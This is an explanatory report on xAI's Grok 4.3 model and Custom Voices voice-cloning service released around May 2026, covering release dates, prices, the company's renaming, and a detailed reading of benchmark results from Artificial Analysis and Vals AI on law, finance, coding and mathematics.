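# Grok 4.3 and Custom Voices: xAI's low-priced model and voice cloning service of May 2026

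## What xAI released and when

Grok is a family of large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents and write code. It comes from xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Most people know Grok as a chatbot, which has its own apps and also answers users on Musk's social network, X. On 30 April 2026, xAI opened Grok 4.3 to software developers at lower prices than the previous version, Grok 4.20 (which some articles shorten to 4.2). A day later, xAI added Custom Voices, a service that makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice from a short recording.

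Developers pay to use Grok 4.3 through an API (application programming interface), while the model itself stays on machines run by xAI or by a cloud company that resells it. The developer's program sends a request over the internet, with a secret key that identifies the account, and receives text in reply. xAI charges for the amount of text sent in each direction. An online shop might send Grok a customer's question and the record of the order, then show the reply in its own chat window without mentioning Grok. xAI has sold access in this way since 4 November 2024, when the API opened in public beta, according to xAI's *Release Notes*.

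### The terms

A *token* is the unit of text that models read and write, and xAI charges by the token. A short common word is usually one token, while a longer or rarer word splits into several, so "untranslatable" might become "un", "translat" and "able". Grok 4.3 also produces *reasoning tokens*, text it generates while working towards an answer. xAI bills these at the same rate as the answer, as the technology news site VentureBeat explained in *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price* (2026). If the shop's customer gets a reply of 100 tokens and the model generated 900 tokens of reasoning first, the shop pays for 1,000 tokens of output.

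Developers can influence how much reasoning Grok 4.3 does through the *reasoning effort* setting in the request, which can be none, low, medium or high. Sorting emails into complaints and orders can run on none or low, while checking whether two clauses of a loan agreement contradict each other calls for high.

Grok 4.3 can take into account up to one million tokens of text in one request, including the question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. VentureBeat compares this limit, called the *context window*, to several thick novels or the entire code of a medium-sized application. A company with a larger archive has to split it up, or search it first and send only the relevant parts.

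An *agent* is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools and reacting to the results. For example, a shop's agent comparing three suppliers might search the web, open their price lists, find that one is out of date, and search again before comparing the prices. The web search is a *server-side tool*, which means xAI runs it on its own machines when the model calls it. Developers run other tools themselves. If the task requires the shop's stock figures, the model sends back a request for them and the shop's program looks them up.

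The *Intelligence Index*, compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines scores from several tests. Grok 4.3 scored 53 at its launch. The firm changes the contents of the index between versions, so a score from May 2026 measures something slightly different from a score on a later version. An *Elo rating*, a method that comes from chess, is based on paired comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two models' work on the same task. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Models with equal ratings should each win half of their comparisons, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent.

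*Text to speech* software reads written text aloud in a synthetic voice. A *voice clone* is a synthetic voice made to sound like a particular person, which a podcaster could use to turn a script into an episode without recording it. A *speaker embedding* is a list of numbers that represents how a voice sounds. Two recordings of the same person should give similar lists even if the words differ, so xAI compares the lists from the consent recording and the voice sample to check that the same person made both.

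### The dates

xAI's own log gives a date for Custom Voices and for every later Grok model, but it has no entry for the arrival of Grok 4.3 on the API. That date has to come from the press and from companies that resell the model. One of these is Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many different models and shows a release date in Vercel's *Grok 4.3*. Three large cloud companies, whose customers can use the model through an account they already have, also published dates: Oracle in *Use xAI Grok 4.3 in OCI Generative AI* (2026), Google in Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3*, and Amazon in AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026). For the beta, the source is a post by Musk, which Basenor's *Grok 4.3 Beta Is Live* (2026) reported.

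| Date in 2026 | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Grok 4.20 on xAI's API | xAI |
| 17 April | Grok 4.3, early beta for subscribers | Basenor |
| 30 April | Grok 4.3 on xAI's API | Vercel |
| 1 May | Custom Voices | xAI |
| 1 May | Grok 4.3 on Oracle's cloud | Oracle |
| 27 May | Grok 4.3 on Google Cloud, as a preview | Google Cloud |
| 15 June | Grok 4.3 on Amazon Bedrock | AWS |
| 8 July | Grok 4.5 | xAI |
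| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | xAI |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | xAI |

xAI was still changing Grok 4.3 during the April beta. Musk promised improvements almost every day, with formal release notes to follow. VentureBeat describes the beta as a test for subscribers to SuperGrok, xAI's own plan at $30 a month, and to Premium+, a $40 plan on X. Anything written about Grok 4.3 between 17 and 30 April may therefore not apply to the model later sold to developers.

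The first outside test results came with the API release on 30 April. On 1 May, VentureBeat reported scores from Artificial Analysis and from Vals AI, a firm that tests models on legal and financial work. It also reported that xAI had launched both the model and the voice service "last night", which would date Custom Voices to the evening of 30 April. The service is listed under 1 May in xAI's log, but the discrepancy is probably only a matter of hours.

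Some guides give 6 May as the date of general availability. Apidog (2026), a guide from a maker of API software, lists three stages: the beta on 17 April, API access on 30 April and "full general availability" on 6 May. It cites no source for the third. The most likely explanation is that xAI publicised the model again that week. The Tech Outlook's *Grok 4.3 now live on the xAI API*, a short news item from early May, reports that the company "has now announced" that the model is widely available. But nothing suggests that access changed that day. VentureBeat had described the model as open to all API users on 1 May, Oracle was offering it by then, and another developer's guide, Codersera's *Grok 4.3* (2026), dates the general API release to 30 April. That is the date to use when judging a price or a test result.

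The Google Cloud version accepts at most 200,000 tokens of context, a fifth of what xAI's own API allows, so a long bundle of contracts that fits in xAI's API may be too large for Google Cloud. Amazon began selling the model only three weeks before xAI released a successor. It sells the model through Bedrock, its service for renting models from several companies, which had not carried xAI's models before.

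### What xAI published

The main document is xAI's product page, *Grok 4.3*, which describes the model as fast, reliable, and good at calling tools and following instructions. The page gives the context window, the prices and the four levels of reasoning effort, and says the model handles text and images. It lists usage limits of 37 requests a second and ten million tokens a minute. It also lists function calling, in which the model asks the developer's program to look something up, and structured outputs, which are answers in a fixed format that another program can read, such as a name, a date and an amount in separate fields.

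xAI published no test results of its own for Grok 4.3. A newsletter by Vector Engineering Lab said xAI had "quietly released" the model, and used Artificial Analysis's scores instead. The claims that The Tech Outlook passed on in early May rest largely on rankings by Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, along with a claim to the lowest hallucination rate on the market (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). By contrast, when xAI launched its next model, Grok 4.5, in July, the announcement included a chart that put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Anyone judging Grok 4.3 therefore depends almost wholly on outside testers, which is only a limited drawback because a company that publishes its own scores also chooses which tests to show.

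Several articles from the launch disagree with xAI's product page and could mislead developers. VentureBeat, The Tech Outlook and Apidog all wrote that the model always reasons before it answers, but xAI's page now lists a reasoning setting of "none", as did AWS's announcement on 15 June. xAI may have added the setting after the launch, though its log does not mention it. Apidog and Codersera also say the model accepts video input, whereas xAI and Google Cloud list only text and images. A developer would be wise to test video input before relying on it.

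Custom Voices had a fuller launch. xAI's announcement, *Custom Voices*, suggested several uses: a customer service line with its own recognisable voice, audiobooks in the author's voice, game characters, a chief executive's speeches in several languages, and voices for people who have lost the ability to speak. Using a cloned voice costs no more than the normal charge for speech.

### The company and its names

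xAI changed owner, staff and name within a few months of these releases. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. The two companies did not disclose the terms, Fortune (2026) reported, but The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) puts xAI's value in the deal at $250 billion. On 12 March Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was having it rebuilt from the foundations, a post that Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) linked to a run of departures.

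By 28 March, all of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left xAI. The Next Web counts eleven of them and VentureBeat counts ten. Manuel Kroiss, one of the last to leave, had led the pretraining team. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a large body of text. Grok 4.3 went into beta three weeks later.

After the sale, the company traded as SpaceXAI, the name Axios used in July. On 4 October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) connects the change with President Trump's wish for "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" as the usual term. xAI has since put the new name into old entries in its log, some from 2024, but the developer interface is still called the "xAI API". All three names refer to the same business, so someone looking for a contract, price list or news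 report may have to search for all of them.

### Where Grok 4.3 stands now

Grok 4.3 was xAI's leading general model for about ten weeks. VentureBeat reported that xAI urged all developers to move to it at its release, calling it the company's "most intelligent and fastest model". Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July (17 July for users in the European Union), Grok 4.6 five weeks after that, and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. xAI's guidance to developers, dated the same day, is to use Grok 4.7 for everything except audio, images and video.

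All three successors to Grok 4.3 cost more per token, and Grok 4.6 and 4.7 have a context window of 500,000 tokens, half that of Grok 4.3. xAI lists no setting that turns reasoning off for any of the three; the lowest is "low". Developers who send very long documents, or who need quick, cheap answers to simple questions, may still have reason to prefer Grok 4.3.

Grok 4.3 remains on sale. xAI's product page still lists a price, and Amazon says in AWS's *Grok 4.3* that it will not withdraw the model from Bedrock before 15 June 2027. xAI's log, up to 13 November 2026, lists no retirement date for the model. This is weak evidence that it will stay available, because the log also has no entry for the retirement of eight older Grok models, which Apidog reported would happen on 15 May.

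Developers can use a cloned voice for text to speech or, through xAI's Speech to Speech API, in live conversation. xAI released two new models for live conversation, Grok Voice 2.0 on 29 July and Grok Voice 3.0 on 14 October. Any assessment from May of how a cloned voice sounds in conversation therefore applies to a model that xAI has since replaced twice.

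## Reading the Artificial Analysis scores

Most early articles about Grok 4.3 relied on one number, its score of 53 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis runs the index's tests itself and gives every model the same instructions. The score is useful for a first comparison, but it is an average over very different kinds of work, and most buyers need a model for only one or two of them.

### The ten tests

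Version 4.0 of the index, used from January to June 2026, combined the ten tests that Artificial Analysis listed on its site in late April. The grouping below follows Vyas's *LLM Benchmarks*, and the details come from Artificial Analysis's methodology page.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce finished files for 220 work tasks from 44 occupations |
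| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a simulated phone customer fix a fault, in 114 cases |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Do 44 technical jobs by typing commands, such as recovering a password |
| Coding | SciCode | Write Python code for scientific calculations |
| General | AA-LCR | Answer 100 questions, each on about 100,000 tokens of documents |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer 6,000 factual questions from memory, or decline when unsure |
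| General | IFBench | Follow precise instructions on counting, formatting and wording, in 294 questions |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer 2,158 very hard questions in mathematics, science and the humanities |
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 multiple-choice science questions that most non-experts get wrong |
| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solve 70 unpublished research-level physics problems |

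Each category counts for a quarter of the total. Most of the tests measure the percentage of questions or tasks the model gets right, and for several of them the firm runs every question three or five times and averages the results. GDPval-AA produces an Elo rating instead, which the firm converts to the same scale before combining the scores.

Nearly all of the index's test material is English text, so a company will learn little from it about how well Grok answers customers in Polish or reads photographs of damaged goods. The index also doesn't cover speed, where Grok 4.3 did well. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 1.5 minutes per task for Grok 4.3, compared with 3.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 13.5 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

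### The total of 53

Artificial Analysis' launch-day report, *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026), put the model four points above the latest version of Grok 4.20 and just above Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark. Running the whole index cost about 20 per cent less with Grok 4.3 than with Grok 4.20. The score of 53 is for high reasoning effort. With reasoning off, the model scored 31, according to Dataconomy's *Grok 4.3 (Non-reasoning)* (2026).

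MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) republishes Artificial Analysis's scores to one decimal place. Its list from 7 June, shortly before Artificial Analysis retired version 4.0, shows which models were ahead.

| Rank | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61.4 |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 60.2 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 57.3 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 57.2 |
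| 5 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 56.8 |
| 6 | Qwen3.7 Max | Alibaba | 56.6 |
| 7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 55.3 |
| 8 | MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 54.7 |
| 9 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 53.8 |
| 10 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 53.6 |
| 11 | Qwen3.7 Plus | Alibaba | 53.3 |
| 12 | Grok 4.3 | xAI | 53.2 |

Some of these models may have come out after 30 April, so Grok 4.3 could have ranked higher on the day of its release. The exact rank matters little, because only 0.6 points separate ninth place from twelfth, too little to choose a model by. The seven-point gap between Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 is a real difference. Grok 4.3 would have led the table when version 4.0 began in January. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that the top score then was 51, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

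### GDPval-AA and the Elo formula

Grok 4.3 improved most on GDPval-AA, the test closest to ordinary office work. Artificial Analysis built it on a set of tasks from OpenAI. The model receives a task and any accompanying files, can search the web and run code, and produces one or more finished files. For the Elo rating, another AI model compares two models' work on the same task without being told which model produced which.

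Grok 4.3 scored 1500, up 321 points from Grok 4.20's 1179. It scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Muse Spark, which were both close to or above it on the overall index, but trailed GPT-5.5 at its "extra high" reasoning setting by 276 points.

The standard formula turns a gap into an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the model's own. For Grok 4.3 against GPT-5.5:

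1. 276 / 400 = 0.69
2. 10^0.69 ≈ 4.9
3. 1 / (1 + 4.9) ≈ 0.17

So the judge should prefer Grok 4.3's work on about 17 per cent of tasks, or one in six.

Against Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 has the higher rating, so the gap is −321:

1. −321 / 400 ≈ −0.80
2. 10^−0.80 ≈ 0.16
3. 1 / (1 + 0.16) ≈ 0.86

Grok 4.3 should therefore win about 86 per cent of comparisons with the model it replaced. By the same method, it should win one in six comparisons with GPT-5.5, up from one in 32 for Grok 4.20, which was 597 points behind GPT-5.5. This is a large improvement, but it still left xAI well behind.

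The 17 per cent win rate compares Grok 4.3's work with GPT-5.5's and doesn't measure how often that work is usable. Grok 4.3 could lose a comparison because both models produced a usable spreadsheet and GPT-5.5's was slightly better laid out, or both could have made the same serious mistake. To find out how often the work is good enough, a buyer has to check a sample of it. The rating also depends on the judge's preferences. In version 4.0 the judge was a single Google model, which also judged Google's own models. Artificial Analysis replaced it in June with a panel of three models from different companies.

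The 321-point gain on GDPval-AA may account for roughly two points of the four-point rise in the index. This estimate assumes that the two agent tests had equal weight, because the methodology page has no per-test weights for version 4.0. It also assumes that Artificial Analysis converted GDPval-AA ratings as it does those of a newer Elo test, AA-Briefcase, by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. The estimate suggests that a buyer with no use for an office agent would see a smaller improvement over Grok 4.20 than the total implies.

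### Customer support and exact instructions

On τ²-Bench Telecom, Grok 4.3 scored 98 per cent, five points more than Grok 4.20 and level with GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each case begins with a customer whose phone has a fault, such as mobile data that has stopped working. Another AI model plays the customer and can change settings on the phone, so Grok has to give instructions as well as use its own tools. The case counts as solved only if the phone works at the end. With 114 cases and three attempts at each, 98 per cent means about seven failures in 342 attempts.

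This is a good result on a test that had become too easy. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced it with τ³-Bench Banking, in which the model has to find the right rule among about 700 policy documents before it changes a customer's account. Grok 4.5 had the best score in early July, at 33 per cent. A bank or insurer with a long rulebook should expect results closer to those on the banking test than the telecom test. The telecom score is a better guide for a business whose support staff follow short, fixed procedures.

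Grok 4.3 scored 81 per cent on IFBench at high reasoning effort, the same as Grok 4.20. The test uses instructions that a program can check, such as how many times a word must appear or how the answer must end. Artificial Analysis marks it leniently. If an answer fails, the checker tries it again without the first or last line, or without asterisks, and accepts it if any of these versions passes. A developer's program that expects only a product code may stop if it receives "Here is the code:" on the line above. The structured outputs on xAI's feature list are meant for cases like this. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench from the index in June because it no longer separated the leading models.

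### How accuracy and hallucination can rise together

On AA-Omniscience, Grok 4.3 answered more questions correctly than Grok 4.20 but also made things up more often. Its accuracy rose by eight points, while its non-hallucination rate fell by eight points.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that it does not answer correctly. It is the share of these that the model answers wrongly, instead of declining or giving a partial answer. The non-hallucination rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would have an accuracy of zero and a non-hallucination rate of 100%.

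In July, Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) gave the underlying figures for two of the models. Grok 4.3 had an accuracy of 35 per cent and a hallucination rate of 25 per cent, and Grok 4.5 had 52 and 54. Taking away the changes reported in April leaves about 27 and 17 for Grok 4.20. For every 100 questions, that works out as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
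|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 12 | 61 | 69% |
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 | 68% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 | 67% |

The Grok models differed mainly in how often they answered. Grok 4.3 answered about twelve more questions per hundred than Grok 4.20, eight of them correctly and four incorrectly. Its answers were about as reliable as Grok 4.20's. The same is true of Grok 4.5's answers, despite a hallucination rate more than twice as high.

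Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The test's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Grok 4.3 gained about four points on it. That equal weighting suits someone preparing for a pub quiz, but a pharmacy answering questions about doses would probably prefer Grok 4.20, which left more questions unanswered. The models had no documents or web search in this test, and giving them the relevant text may change the result considerably.

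Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, followed by Grok 4.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which were roughly level. These results don't support the claim, repeated in the press in early May, that Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate on the market.

### Why the version number matters

Grok 4.3's April score of 53 isn't comparable with the scores Artificial Analysis reported in September, which came from a version of the index with harder tests. On that version, the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. Grok 4.3 scored 25 on it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs Grok 4.3*. The index version is also numbered 4.3, but this is unrelated to Grok's number.

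| Index version | In use in 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June | 53 | 61, Claude Opus 4.8 (7 June) |
| 4.1 | June to August | 38 | 60, Claude Fable 5 (June) |
| 4.1.1 | August to September | 38 | 63, Claude Opus 5 (August) |
| 4.3 | September to October | 25 | 53, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
| 5.0 | from 27 October | apparently not tested | 58, Claude Opus 5.5 |

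The score of 38 for version 4.1 is calculated from the July report, which put Grok 4.5 at 54, 16 points ahead of its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3* lists the 38 for version 4.1.1 directly. The table omits version 4.2, which lasted less than a month.

Grok 4.3's score fell 15 points in June after Artificial Analysis removed two tests on which it did well, IFBench and τ²-Bench Telecom, so the drop does not mean the model got that much worse. The new banking test counted for 14 per cent of the total, and at that weight, replacing a score of 98 with one of at most 33 takes about nine points off the average.

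A fixed conversion between versions would not solve the problem, because models' scores do not all change by the same amount. GPT-5.5 fell by only five points between versions 4.0 and 4.1, from 60 to 55, so its lead over Grok 4.3 grew from seven points to 17 without a new release from either company. This is probably because version 4.1 gave more weight to long agent tasks, where GPT-5.5 was well ahead. The order of models can also change between versions. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost two points behind Grok 4.3 on version 4.0 and six points ahead on version 4.1.

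Elo ratings have the same problem. In June the firm reset the GDPval-AA scale so that human experts stood at 1000, which moved GPT-5.5 from 1776 to 1531. Grok 4.3 had scored 1500 on the old scale in April, 276 points behind GPT-5.5. In July Grok 4.5 scored 1543 on the new scale, 12 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Comparing the two Grok scores directly would make xAI's progress over those ten weeks look much smaller than it was.

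The firm changes the tests for two reasons. First, once the leading models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer distinguish between them. This had happened before, and the top score fell from 73 to about 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Second, AI companies can tune their models to public questions. When it announced version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, to 40 per cent, to make this harder. The share has since risen to 60 per cent. These changes make the newest version a better test of the newest models but make old scores hard to use. For anyone who keeps a comparison table, it is sensible to record the version and date with every score, as the AI researcher Raschka (2026) does in *AA Intelligence Index*.

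### The latest standing

Grok 4.3's most recent score is 25, on version 4.3 of the index. That is less than half the leaders' 53 and well below the 44 of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 26, still only a point ahead of Grok 4.3, after leading it by half a point in June.

Version 5 of the index came out on 27 October with nine tests, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. None of the ten tests from April remains unchanged. Version 5 drops GDPval-AA and revises AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam. Grok 4.3 seems to have no score on version 5. The website Globaia, which used the index for a chart of AI progress, switched to another source in November because version 5 covered only the newest models. Grok 4.3 would probably score below 25 if the firm tested it again. For comparison,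 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored at least 42 on version 4.3 and 32 on version 5.

A buyer choosing between Grok models can still use the August results, in which Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, which was 23 points higher than Grok 4.3 on the same version. For comparisons over longer periods, the firm launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5. The firm says this index puts models released years apart on one scale, using a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability together.

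By late November, Artificial Analysis had marked Grok 4.3 as "deprecated" and was suggesting Grok 4.6 instead. The testing firm applied the label itself, and it does not mean xAI has withdrawn the model. The firm still measures Grok 4.3's speed, but every 18 hours rather than every six.

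## Reading the results on law, finance, coding and long tasks

Grok 4.3's best results at launch came from two tests of legal and financial reading, both run by Vals AI. The firm works with outside specialists to write its questions and keeps most of them private so that AI companies can't train their models on the answers. It also limits how often anyone can run the private sets, according to *Investing in Vals*, an article by a16z, a venture capital firm that backs Vals.

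In July 2025, Vals AI's *Updates* (2025) reported that an earlier xAI model, Grok 4, had set records on public tests of mathematics and science but was only average on Vals AI's private legal tests.

### The CaseLaw test

*CaseLaw v2* tests models on questions about Canadian court judgments, which they receive along with each question. Vals AI built it with Jurisage, a legal technology start-up, from decisions too recent to have been in the models' training data. Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026) lists 300 validation questions, normally used for trial runs, and 104 test questions. Some questions require the model to choose the best precedent for a given situation from several cases. Others require a calculation, a chronology or an exact quotation. Another AI model grades the answers, and since November 2025 this has been OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

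Vals AI's *CaseLaw Benchmark* gives an example of how models lose marks, taken from the first version of the test. Models had to identify the mitigating factors a court had considered in the case of a man who had carried a handgun despite a weapons ban. The full answer needed two passages from different parts of the judgment. Models generally found the first, but only some found the second. Vals AI reports the same weakness on version 2, where models often find only part of the relevant text or answer from general knowledge.

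Grok 4.3 came first of 54 models. These are some of the scores from the final table, dated 4 May 2026:

| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok 4.3 | 79.31% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 73.42% |
| 3 | GPT-4.1 | 69.88% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.38% |
| 7 | GPT-5.5 | 66.24% |
| 9 | Grok 4 | 65.81% |
| 12 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.84% |
| 38 | Grok 4.20 | 54.45% |

GPT-5.5 was seven points ahead of Grok 4.3 on the Intelligence Index but 13 points behind it here. A law firm that chose a model by the general ranking would have missed the one that did best on this kind of reading. A firm using Grok would still have to check its work, because about one answer in five was wrong.

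### How much of the lead could be luck

A different set of 104 questions would have produced a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For Grok 4.3:

1. 0.793 × 0.207 ≈ 0.164
2. 0.164 / 104 ≈ 0.0016
3. √0.0016 ≈ 0.04

The standard error is therefore about 4 points. The usual 95 per cent range extends two standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 71 to 87 per cent. GPT-5.1's score of 73 is inside that range.

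This makes the lead look weaker than it is, because both models answered the same questions, so a hard set would have been hard for both. The comparison depends on the questions that only one model got right. Grok 4.3's lead of 5.9 points equals about six questions. If Grok alone was right on eight questions and GPT-5.1 alone on two, equally good models would produce a split at least that favourable to Grok only about one time in 20. If the split was 20 to 14, the lead would still be six questions, but chance would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in five. Vals AI's table has only the totals, so the real split is unknown.

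Vals AI has also run the test several times per model since February 2026, which evens out variation in a model's answers but doesn't make the questions more typical of legal work. The published scores all match whole-number counts out of 933 (740 for Grok 4.3), which probably means 311 marks in each of three runs, or about three marks per question. If the 311 marks were independent, the standard error would be 2.3 points, but marks for the same question tend to rise and fall together, so the standard error is probably between 2.3 and 4 points.

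Grok 4.3 was very likely among the best models on CaseLaw v2 in May, and probably the best. Its first place doesn't show how it compares with models released since then, because the final table came out four days after Grok 4.3 reached the API. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models, on the grounds that scores have stopped improving.

### The 25-point gain over Grok 4.20

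Grok 4.3 scored 24.9 points more than Grok 4.20, an unusually large gain for one release. The gain is partly due to Grok 4.20's poor result, which was 11.4 points below that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025. Grok 4.3 scored 13.5 points more than Grok 4, which had xAI's previous best result in the table.

Anyone checking this will find three different CaseLaw scores for Grok 4:

| Date | Test and grader | Grok 4's score |
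|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | First version of CaseLaw | 80.6% |
| About August 2025 | CaseLaw v2, graded by GPT-4 Turbo | 76.2% |
| May 2026 | CaseLaw v2, graded by GPT-5.1, several runs | 65.8% |

Only the 65.8 is comparable with Grok 4.3's 79.3. The middle score, from Vals AI's old results page *Grok 4*, came from a different grader, and comparing it with 79.3 would understate xAI's gain since Grok 4 as only three points. GPT-4.1's score also fell over the same period, from 78.1 to 69.9 per cent, most likely because the new grader is stricter.

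Grok 4.3 improved but was also slower, averaging 43 seconds per question compared with 11 for Grok 4.20. The delay hardly matters to a solicitor preparing a case, but it would matter to someone calling a legal helpline.

### CorpFin

*CorpFin* tests how well a model reads credit agreements, the contracts under which banks lend to large companies. These are often more than 200 pages long. The test has 858 questions on 43 agreements, and each model answers every question three times: with only the relevant pages, with about 80 pages, and with as much of the agreement as fits in its context window. Some questions ask for a name or a number. Others require knowing trade jargon. For example, a model may have to say whether the contract contains a "Chewy blocker", a clause that stops a subsidiary from escaping its debt obligations.

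The Decoder's *xAI drops Grok 4.3 with steep price cuts* reported that Grok 4.3 also ranked first on this test at launch. By 12 August, Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) listed it eighth of 134 models, with 68.53 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was first with 73.19, and GPT-5.5, which was already out when Grok 4.3 arrived, had 68.42. If neither Grok's score nor GPT-5.5's has changed since April, Grok led at launch by about one question in 858, which would be more fairly described as a tie.

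Vals AI has now archived CorpFin as well. It had dropped the test from its main index in May because the scores no longer separated the models well enough.

In the last table, Grok 4.5 scored 67.41 per cent and Grok 4.6 scored 66.16, both slightly below Grok 4.3. The differences are small enough to be chance, but a lender that uses Grok 4.3 to read loan contracts has no reason, from these scores, to expect better results from upgrading.

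Vals AI sells a separate set of 340 CorpFin practice questions, on 17 other agreements, which AI companies can use to improve their models. A company that bought them could raise its score without seeing the test, and its model might then do less well on other kinds of contracts. CaseLaw may have the same weakness. There is no sign that xAI bought the CorpFin questions.

### Coding and work with tools

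Grok 4.3 does much worse on tests where it has to act as an agent. Vals AI still lists it on 20 other tests. The table shows seven of them, and the rankings include models released after Grok 4.3.

| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.3's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answer hard science questions | 88.6% | 91.4% | 22 of 138 |
| LegalBench | Do short legal reasoning exercises | 77.7% | 84.5% | 32 of 151 |
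| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming puzzles | 84.3% | 84.5% | 39 of 143 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 86.3% | 85.8% | 53 of 138 |
| SWE-bench | Fix faults in real software | 72.2% | 71.4% | 57 of 88 |
| Finance Agent v2 | Research companies as a junior analyst would | 28.5% | 37.7% | 67 of 81 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Do technical jobs by typing commands | 44.2% | 42.0% | 66 of 75 |

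The two finance tests show the difference most clearly. Grok 4.3 ranked near the top on CorpFin, which gives it a contract and a question about it. It ranked near the bottom on Finance Agent, where it has to find the right documents before it can answer. An investment firm could reasonably use Grok 4.3 to pull terms out of a contract that an analyst has already found, but asking it to research a company from scratch would be much riskier.

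Grok 4.3 also did not improve on Grok 4.20 at practical coding. Its scores on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench were slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Grok 4.5 is clearly better, scoring 86.6 per cent on SWE-bench in Vals AI's *Grok 4.5* (2026), so software teams have little reason to stay with Grok 4.3.

Vals AI also gives Grok 4.3 an overall accuracy of 48.28 per cent, barely above the 47.65 per cent for Grok 4.20 in Vals AI's *Grok 4.20 (Reasoning)* (2026). Like Artificial Analysis, Vals AI changes what goes into its index, so the overall figure is a poor guide to progress. Grok 4.5 scores only 44.72 per cent overall, although it beats Grok 4.3 by 15 points on SWE-bench. In April the index included CaseLaw and CorpFin, as Vyas noted. The current formula, in Vals AI's *Vals Index*, uses neither, and law now counts for only 8 per cent of the total.

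A fairer comparison uses the 17 current tests that were run on both models. Grok 4.3 averaged 51.6 per cent on these and Grok 4.20 averaged 48.1 per cent. Grok 4.3 did better on eleven tests and worse on six. The improvement was modest overall but much larger in reading legal documents.

### ProofBench

Grok 4.3 scored 11 per cent at launch on *ProofBench*, Vals AI's test of advanced mathematics. The test has 100 private problems at late undergraduate or graduate level. The model has to write each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It has up to 40 turns per problem to search a library of known results and try out parts of a proof. It can submit only once per problem and gets no credit for a partial proof.

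A model can score low because it is weak at mathematics or because it fails to submit a proof. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) describes models that run out of turns without submitting anything, sometimes after a long search for a theorem that doesn't exist. DeepSeek V4 proved nearly everything it submitted but scored only 16 per cent because it rarely submitted. Grok 4.3's 11 per cent could reflect either problem.

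By 29 October four systems had solved all 100 problems on this test. Vals AI had revised the test by then, so the new scores aren't comparable with the 11 per cent. Grok 4.3 isn't in the new table, but its successors are. Grok 4.5 scored 31 per cent and Grok 4.6 scored 51, but Grok 4.7 scored only 26.

Few offices need formal proofs, so the test is more relevant to other work in which one wrong step ruins the result and the model has to stop when the task is complete.

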